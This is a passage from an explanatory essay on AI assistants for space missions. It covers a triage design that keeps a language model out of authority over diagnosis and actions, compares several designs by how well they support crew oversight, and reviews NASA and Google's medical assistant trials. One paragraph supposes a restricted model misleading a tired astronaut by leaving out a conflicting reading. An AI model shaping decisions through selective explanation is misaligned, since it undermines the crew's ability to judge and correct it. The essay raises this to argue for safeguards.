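- A state manager keeps the official record of the problem, including the possible causes, the evidence and any uncertainty.
- A diagnostic program ranks the causes. The language model cannot change the ranking or decide how certain it is.
- An authority layer checks every request against permissions and safety limits, and determines whether the crew must confirm it.
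- A separate program carries out approved actions through fixed, predictable steps.

The system does not treat the conversation as a record of the vehicle's condition. If the model's output wrongly states that a vent is closed, the vent's status in the state manager does not change. When an astronaut reports a smell or a noise, the model reads the report back for confirmation, and the system stores both the original words and the model's interpretation so that someone can later check the interpretation for errors.

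The state manager also distinguishes between a measurement that found nothing, a measurement that failed and one that nobody has made. Suppose the crew estimates a 20 percent chance of a real ammonia leak. A working sensor would miss the leak 10 percent of the time and correctly read zero 99 percent of the time when there was none. (These figures are invented.) By Bayes' rule, a zero reading lowers the chance of a leak to

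(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.99) = 2.5 percent

If the sensor failed and the software treated the missing result as zero, it would report the same reassuring 2.5 percent with no evidence for it.

The system follows the same steps for each new piece of information. The language model proposes a question, a data request or a robot inspection, and the authority layer checks it. For an inspection, the robot receives a target, a list of permitted sensors, conditions for stopping and a time limit. Another program checks the age, source and quality of the result before the state manager accepts it. The diagnostic program then updates its ranking, and the language model explains to the crew what changed and which responses are available. The crew can accept, change, refuse or postpone a response, and controllers on Earth can review the full record later.

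Lopez-Francos and colleagues separate "epistemic" actions, which gather information, from "operational" actions, which change the vehicle or commit the crew to a serious response. Operational actions need the crew's approval, except for pre-approved safing. When nobody is aboard, the software may carry out only actions that people have authorised in advance and that it can reverse. The model also cannot decide on its own that a problem is solved.

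Some actions belong to both categories. Restarting the relay computer in 2015 changed the Station's equipment, but it also let controllers learn whether that computer had caused the alarm. The design treats a restart as operational, which is the safer choice. Even a simple inspection can delay other work, because a robot sent to one place cannot examine another at the same time, and a crew answering questions has less time for other tasks.

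In a second example, the voltage at a lunar base becomes unstable and a power connector heats up. The cause could be the equipment at either end, the connector or the cable, and remote readings may not show which. A robot takes close-up images in visible light and infrared. If they show a loose, dusty connector next to a normal cable, the connector is the most likely cause. The crew can then disconnect that part of the network, send power by another route, or approve a repair.

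The team built a prototype of the ammonia scenario on a small computer, using openly available models for speech, images and coordination. A tabletop robot spoke to the user, and a wheeled robot drove to a mock equipment rack. During the demonstration, the software ruled out sending a person into the closed area. After the crew approved a restart of the simulated faulty component, the system checked that the false reading was gone and used a separate input to confirm the absence of ammonia.

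This single demonstration showed that the components could be integrated, but not that they improved diagnosis. It also did not test the state manager with missing, delayed or conflicting evidence, which it is meant to handle and a real crew would probably face. Lopez-Francos and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy, workload, trust and decision quality in simulated missions.

A restricted model still influences the crew because it determines which information to seek first and how to describe the result. An explanation that omits one conflicting reading could persuade a tired astronaut to approve the wrong action, even if the official record is complete. The crew therefore needs a way to see the ranking and the original evidence without going through the model.

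### Three questions for comparing the designs

The table compares what each assistant may do without a request, what the crew can check, and what would still work with the language model turned off. The last column is based on the systems' designs, not on tests.

| Design | What it may do unasked | What the crew can check | What remains without the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | Nothing, since it only answers questions | The procedure behind an answer | The procedures |
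| METIS, with a language model added | Monitor telemetry, change plans and send commands | The agents' reasoning and plans, if the crew has time to review them | The four agents |
| AMAIA | Raise alerts, which is one of its design goals | The state of each device on the habitat's display | Common commands through the classifier, and the display |
| Surface Avatar assistant | Nothing, since it only answers questions | Whether a suggested command is available on the control screen | All of the robot controls |
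| Triage design | Start a conversation after an alarm and propose ways to gather evidence | The evidence, its source and its effect on the ranking | Alarms, safing, the official record and the diagnostic program |

CORE and the Surface Avatar assistant are the easiest to refuse because they only give advice. METIS would be the hardest to supervise. It could still control the vehicle with its language model switched off, so the crew would need a separate way to stop the agent that sends commands. AMAIA has a useful fallback for simple tasks, but the crew would need other tools for problems that require several steps.

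The triage design keeps the most diagnostic help when the language model is unavailable, provided the crew can still access that help. In the prototype, people received alerts and explanations through the talking robot. A spacecraft would also need an ordinary display for reading the evidence, asking for an inspection and approving a response, and the crew would have to practise with it to keep their skills. In the proposed trials in simulated missions, researchers could switch off the model partway through a fault and check whether the crew can still finish the diagnosis in time.

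## 2025 and 2026: medical decision support without a doctor on call

Crews depend on Earth for medical care much as they do for repairs. NASA appoints some astronauts as crew medical officers, whether or not they are physicians. Flight surgeons, the doctors who look after astronauts from the ground, advise them when someone falls ill. Jacobs writes in *NASA and Google developed an AI medical assistant to keep astronauts healthy* that Station crews can consult a doctor almost instantly, receive new medicines every few weeks and return to Earth within hours. A crew on its way to Mars could do none of these things.

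In August 2025, Google announced that it and NASA were testing software to help a crew medical officer who has no doctor on call. In January 2026, an illness cut short a mission to the International Space Station for the first time.

### The early return of Crew-11

On 7 January 2026, the Station's commander, Mike Fincke, was eating dinner when he found he could not speak. He remembered no pain, and the episode lasted about 20 minutes, according to Dunn's *He suddenly couldn't speak in space*. His six crewmates gathered around him within seconds. Smithsonian Magazine's *An Astronaut's Sudden Inability to Speak Prompted the ISS's First Medical Evacuation* reports that flight surgeons on the ground then helped them stabilise him.

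Station crews can stitch wounds, take blood and perform ultrasound scans (Scientific American's *Astronauts Return to Earth in First ISS Medical Evacuation*). Fincke's crewmates had often used the ultrasound machine to track changes in their own bodies, and he said that it "came in super handy" (Storey, *NASA astronaut describes ordeal of first-ever medical evacuation from ISS*). But he also needed advanced imaging that the Station did not have. James Polk, NASA's chief health and medical officer, wanted to finish the examination on Earth because staying in orbit without a diagnosis left a "lingering risk", according to The Space Review.

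NASA announced on 8 January that all four members of Fincke's mission, Crew-11, would come home about a month early. They splashed down near San Diego on 15 January, less than 11 hours after leaving the Station, and went to a hospital. Three people ran the Station until the next crew launched on 13 February (Dinner, *NASA reveals the astronaut who required 1st medical evacuation from the International Space Station*, 2026).

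In late March, doctors still did not know what had happened. They had ruled out a heart attack, and Fincke said he had not been choking. The Washington Times (2026) reported that investigators were considering whether it was connected to the 549 days he had spent in weightlessness over his career.

Polk said NASA's analyses had predicted a medical evacuation from the Station about once every three years (IBTimes UK, *NASA Opts To Err On The Side Of Caution*). At that rate, there would have been about eight evacuations in the Station's 25 years with crews aboard, but there has been only one. Either the analyses overestimated serious illness, or crews and flight surgeons treated more of it in orbit than NASA had assumed. They have treated at least one serious case in orbit. *When Space Missions Become Medical Emergencies* (Howell, 2026) describes an astronaut who developed a blood clot and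 stayed in orbit, with blood thinners and regular ultrasound scans. The Station ran short of the medicine, and a spacecraft brought more.

With the formula used earlier for equipment failures, a rate of one case every three years gives a 63 percent chance of at least one case during a three-year Mars mission, while a rate of one case in 25 years gives 11 percent. Because the lower rate is based on a single case, the true chance could be anywhere from less than 1 percent to nearly 50 percent, even if a Mars crew were no more likely to fall ill than a Station crew.

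### The same illness on the way to Mars

With a one-way delay of more than ten minutes, Fincke's episode would have ended before the first advice arrived. Three crewmates would have had to decide what to do on their own, instead of six with doctors on the line. Flight surgeons could still have studied the ultrasound images afterwards and advised on care in the following days, but they could not have arranged a hospital scan because the ship could not have returned quickly.

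The crew would then have had to keep working with a colleague who might fall ill again. NASA postponed a spacewalk that Fincke had been preparing for the next day. If a Mars ship needed an urgent repair outside, the crew might have to choose between delaying it and sending out someone who could suddenly lose the ability to speak. They would have to weigh the medical risk against how soon the fault would affect the ship.

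Doctors with hospital equipment did not find the cause, so software on board might not have found it either. The software could still have helped the crew rule out the most dangerous causes, choose what to monitor and decide which activities to avoid.

### The Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant

*How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space* (Kelly, 2025) describes NASA and Google's Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant (CMO-DA) as a proof of concept that could help astronauts "autonomously diagnose and treat symptoms" when they cannot reach doctors on Earth. "Autonomously" here means independently of Earth. The assistant advises a crew medical officer or flight surgeon, who makes the decision.

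The astronaut can type, speak or supply images. According to The Jerusalem Post, the system used openly available language models, including Llama 3 and Mistral-3 Small, and its training data covered 250 common medical issues in space. The American Bazaar adds that NASA owns the source code and helped adjust the models.

The assistant follows the order of an ordinary medical consultation:

1. It asks about the symptoms and the patient's medical history.
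2. It guides a physical examination.
3. It proposes a differential diagnosis, which is a list of conditions that could explain the findings, and tests that could help tell them apart.
4. It recommends a plan of care.

The assistant's first version ran on Google's cloud service, which would be of little use near Mars. NASA's researchers later moved it to a ground copy of the Station's Spaceborne Computer, which needs no outside connection. Red Hat, which supports the software they used, says its tool packages each model so that it runs the same way on different machines. A language model does the medical reasoning, and a second model interprets images. The team planned to demonstrate the system to NASA's leaders, who would decide on its further use.

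Running the model locally limits its size. When NASA evaluated an early version, nicknamed "Doc in a Box", its hardware could run models with up to about 27 billion parameters. The evaluators tried the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 were too large.

### Examining the assistant like a medical student

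The evaluators adapted the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), a practical test for medical students and health workers. In a typical OSCE, the candidate sees a series of simulated patients, and an examiner awards points for each action on a checklist, such as asking about allergies. To test the assistant, NASA used simulated spaceflight cases and a volunteer who acted as the crew medical officer. Physicians scored the assistant's recommendations against expert decisions.

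The six-part checklist covered introduction, history, physical examination, clinical reasoning, treatment and communication. In *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation (OSCE) of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Clinical Decision Support System*, Nelson, Al and colleagues (2025) report that Gemma 2 scored 75 percent and Llama 3.1 scored 78.5 percent. They called the smaller model's success a "Cinderella story". Their slides do not give the number of cases, so the 3.5-point difference may be due to chance. They also concluded that the prompt, the written instructions given to the model, was extremely important. The scores therefore apply to a model together with its prompt, and changing either would require a new test.

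Nelson, Garcia and colleagues (2024) report in their abstract of the same title that the assistant did better on diagnosis than on treatment, and occasionally had trouble with complex cases that required more understanding of the context. The weakness in treatment matters more for an isolated crew, because no flight surgeon would be available to correct an unsuitable drug or dose before an urgent treatment began.

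Press reports gave separate results for three scenarios. ITC.ua's *Medical care without a doctor: NASA and Google test AI assistant for long-distance space missions* cites the news site TechCrunch as its source for these results.

| Scenario | Reported score |
|---|---|
| Ankle injury | 88% |
| Ear pain | 80% |
| Flank pain (pain in the side, between the ribs and hip) | 74% |

The order is plausible, because an examiner can see and press an injured ankle, but flank pain could come from a kidney stone, an infection or a strained muscle. The three scores average about 81 percent, which matches neither model's total in the slides, so they may come from a different version or test.

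ITC.ua presents the figures as percentages of correct diagnosis and treatment. If they are OSCE scores, as Kelly's account of the trials suggests, they are percentages of the available points. A hypothetical 25-point checklist shows the difference.

| Part | Points available | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| History | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Physical examination | 5 | 5 | 4 |
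| Clinical reasoning, including the diagnosis | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Treatment | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Communication | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 25 | 19 (76%) | 19 (76%) |

Assistant A, which is thorough and polite but gets the diagnosis wrong, has the same score as Assistant B, which skips several questions but gets the diagnosis and treatment right. A sick astronaut would be much better off with B. Points for good habits make sense in an examination for students because they will see many more patients under supervision. To judge whether an assistant is safe for a crew, evaluators would need to report diagnosis, treatment and dangerous errors separately.

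Even if the assistant had diagnosed all three simulated cases correctly, and the cases were a random sample, evaluators could be 95 percent confident only that it would correctly diagnose more than about 37 percent of such cases. But the cases were not a random sample of medical problems in flight. Their designers knew the answers, whereas real patients may have two conditions at once, forget a symptom or, like Fincke, have an illness that nobody can identify.

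The assistant's benefit also depends on the medical officer using it. Someone who presses the wrong part of the abdomen will give the software misleading information, and someone who trusts it too much may follow a bad recommendation. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to compare medical officers working with and without the assistant. They could build on McCarroll and colleagues (2017), who put physicians and technical professionals, representing the two kinds of medical officer, through four simulations involving abdominal pain. A similar study could give both groups the assistant for half of the cases and include some wrong advice. The assistant might help the non-physicians more but also mislead them more often.

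### Adding ultrasound

An assistant that receives only a description of symptoms depends heavily on what the patient and medical officer notice. NASA has since connected CMO-DA to the Butterfly iQ3, a handheld ultrasound scanner. *NASA Human Research Program's Continue Using of AI Technology to Mitigate Exploration Medical Risk* (Le, 2026) reports that the combination provided real-time diagnostic support during a simulated space mission and reduced the need for help from Earth.

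The scanner is one part of a larger system. The company Ejenta and the Translational Research Institute for Space Health supply a way to combine health data from several sources. NASA's earlier Autonomous Medical Officer Support software (AMOS) provides procedures for taking ultrasound images and using them in diagnosis. NASA also has an agreement to use UpToDate, a medical reference service for doctors, so the assistant can draw on current treatment guidelines. Other parts help with emergency procedures and keep Mission Control informed.

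AMOS addresses a problem that a language model alone cannot solve, which is how to capture a usable ultrasound image without live help from a specialist. The image depends on where the user places the probe and how they tilt it, and a small movement can hide a kidney stone or a blood clot. When an astronaut does a scan on the Station, a specialist on the ground can watch the image and tell them how to move the probe. With a delay of 20 minutes each way, the astronaut has to rely on software or training instead.

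Le describes the result as "autonomous execution of complex medical diagnostics". The word "autonomous" does not specify how much of the work the software did and how much the person with the scanner did. His abstract does not report the number of scans, an error rate or a comparison with expert sonographers. The demonstration therefore showed that the parts could work together in a simulated mission, but not how often an astronaut using them would get a usable image or a correct diagnosis.

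It is also unclear how much the AI added, because ultrasound was useful without AI during Fincke's illness. A fair test would compare scans by astronauts using AI guidance with scans by astronauts using ordinary illustrated instructions. A specialist could judge the images without knowing which method was used.

### A robot that fetches the medical bag

Reports in October 2026 described a robot that Google is developing with NASA to assist the medical officer. TechRadar's *Google is building NASA a robot doctor for use on future deep space missions* gives the example of an astronaut with severe back pain that may come from kidney stones. The astronaut asks for an ultrasound, the robot fetches, prepares, and helps position the equipment, and the medical officer examines the images and decides what to do.

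So far, the robot has done a much simpler task, finding and moving a medical bag, with an 85 percent success rate in early laboratory trials. TechRadar doesn't give the number of attempts. If the robot succeeded in 17 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 62 to 97 percent, but 170 successes in 200 attempts would narrow that range to about 79 to 90 percent.

At 85 percent, the robot would fail about once in seven attempts. That could be acceptable if the failure were harmless and an astronaut could fetch the bag instead. If a second attempt had the same chance of success, the robot would succeed within two attempts about 98 percent of the time. The second attempt would help little if the first failed for a lasting reason, such as a strap that hid the bag from the camera. An 85 percent success rate would be unacceptable for holding a probe against an injured patient.

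The developers test the robot's movements in a physics simulator and are adapting navigation technology from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. According to Infobae, they have also tried about 15 small computers to find ones that could run the robot's models on board with little power. They want astronauts to direct the robot with simple spoken instructions. Between medical tasks, it would move cargo, organise tools and help with maintenance, which would make its weight easier to justify on a mission where illness may be rare.

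Google's Jim Kelly told reporters that the robot might measure vital signs or take simple ultrasound images "under the strict guidance of a human crew medical officer". It is not meant to make clinical decisions. Under this arrangement, the medical officer is clearly in charge while well, but the robot would be most valuable when the medical officer is the patient or is busy with another patient.

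### How a patient differs from a machine

Fault detectors can compare a power system's readings with a physics model, but nobody has a comparable model of a person. Doctors know a lot about how organs work, but not enough to predict one astronaut's blood pressure, sleep and blood chemistry from hour to hour.

The best substitute is often the astronaut's own earlier data. In an invented example, an astronaut's heart normally beats 48 times a minute at rest and now beats 80 times. A general alarm set at 100 would not go off, although the rate is 32 beats above this person's normal resting rate. But a personal baseline from Earth becomes less reliable after six months in weightlessness, and an unusual reading may reflect exercise, worry or a loose sensor.

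Crews also have to respond to medical problems differently from equipment faults. They can switch off a faulty pump, replace it and take it apart to find the cause, but a medical officer has to keep the patient alive while investigating, and some tests carry their own risks. Restarting a computer to see whether an alarm disappears is reasonable, but trying one drug after another may make the patient worse.

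Spaceflight data are scarce because few people have flown, and fewer have stayed for long. NASA plans to train CMO-DA to account for conditions such as microgravity, which is hard when there may be only one known case of an illness in space, or none. Information from Earth can also be misleading, since weightlessness changes how common some medical problems are. For example, it makes bones lose calcium, which raises the risk of kidney stones.

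Suppose that 30 percent of people with a certain pain have a kidney stone on Earth but 60 percent do in space. A scan misses 40 percent of stones and correctly finds nothing in 90 percent of people without one. If the scan finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives a remaining chance of a stone of

Earth: (0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 16 percent

space: (0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 40 percent

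These rates are invented, but an assistant that used the Earth rate could rule out a stone too early even if it read the scan perfectly.

A fault in the spacecraft may be making a crew member ill. A headache, for example, could come from too much carbon dioxide in the cabin, in which case the crew would need to repair the scrubber. ESA's MECA allowed for this connection by having the same electronic partner monitor both the astronaut and the equipment. Its trial in Mars-500 provides little evidence of how well such a system would recognise illness, but the design is a good argument for letting a medical assistant read the cabin's sensors.

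If a crew of four has one medical officer and each person is equally likely to fall ill, the medical officer will be the patient in a quarter of cases. Someone with less training would then have to use the assistant, perhaps while the only person who could recognise bad advice was unconscious. Training a second medical officer would be more dependable than giving the software authority to treat people. When Fincke fell ill, he could not speak, which suggests that the assistant must also work without spoken answers from the patient. It begins by asking about symptoms, so his crewmates would have had to describe what they saw or let him type.

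Privacy is also harder to protect in a small crew. NASA named Fincke only when he asked it to, seven weeks after he fell ill. He declined to give further details because NASA does not want astronauts to hesitate to report health problems. Three companions on a Mars ship would know who was ill, but they would not need to know everything the patient told the assistant. An astronaut who expects the commander or Mission Control to read those conversations may keep quiet about early symptoms, leaving the software without information it needs.

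The complete records engineers want for equipment faults are less suitable for medicine. Before launch, the crew and NASA could agree on who may see which health data, and on when danger to the others would justify wider access. They could also record each astronaut's wishes about treatment, in case that person cannot speak or refuses care the mission seems to require. Treating one person might use most of a drug that others may need later, and no cargo ship could bring more.
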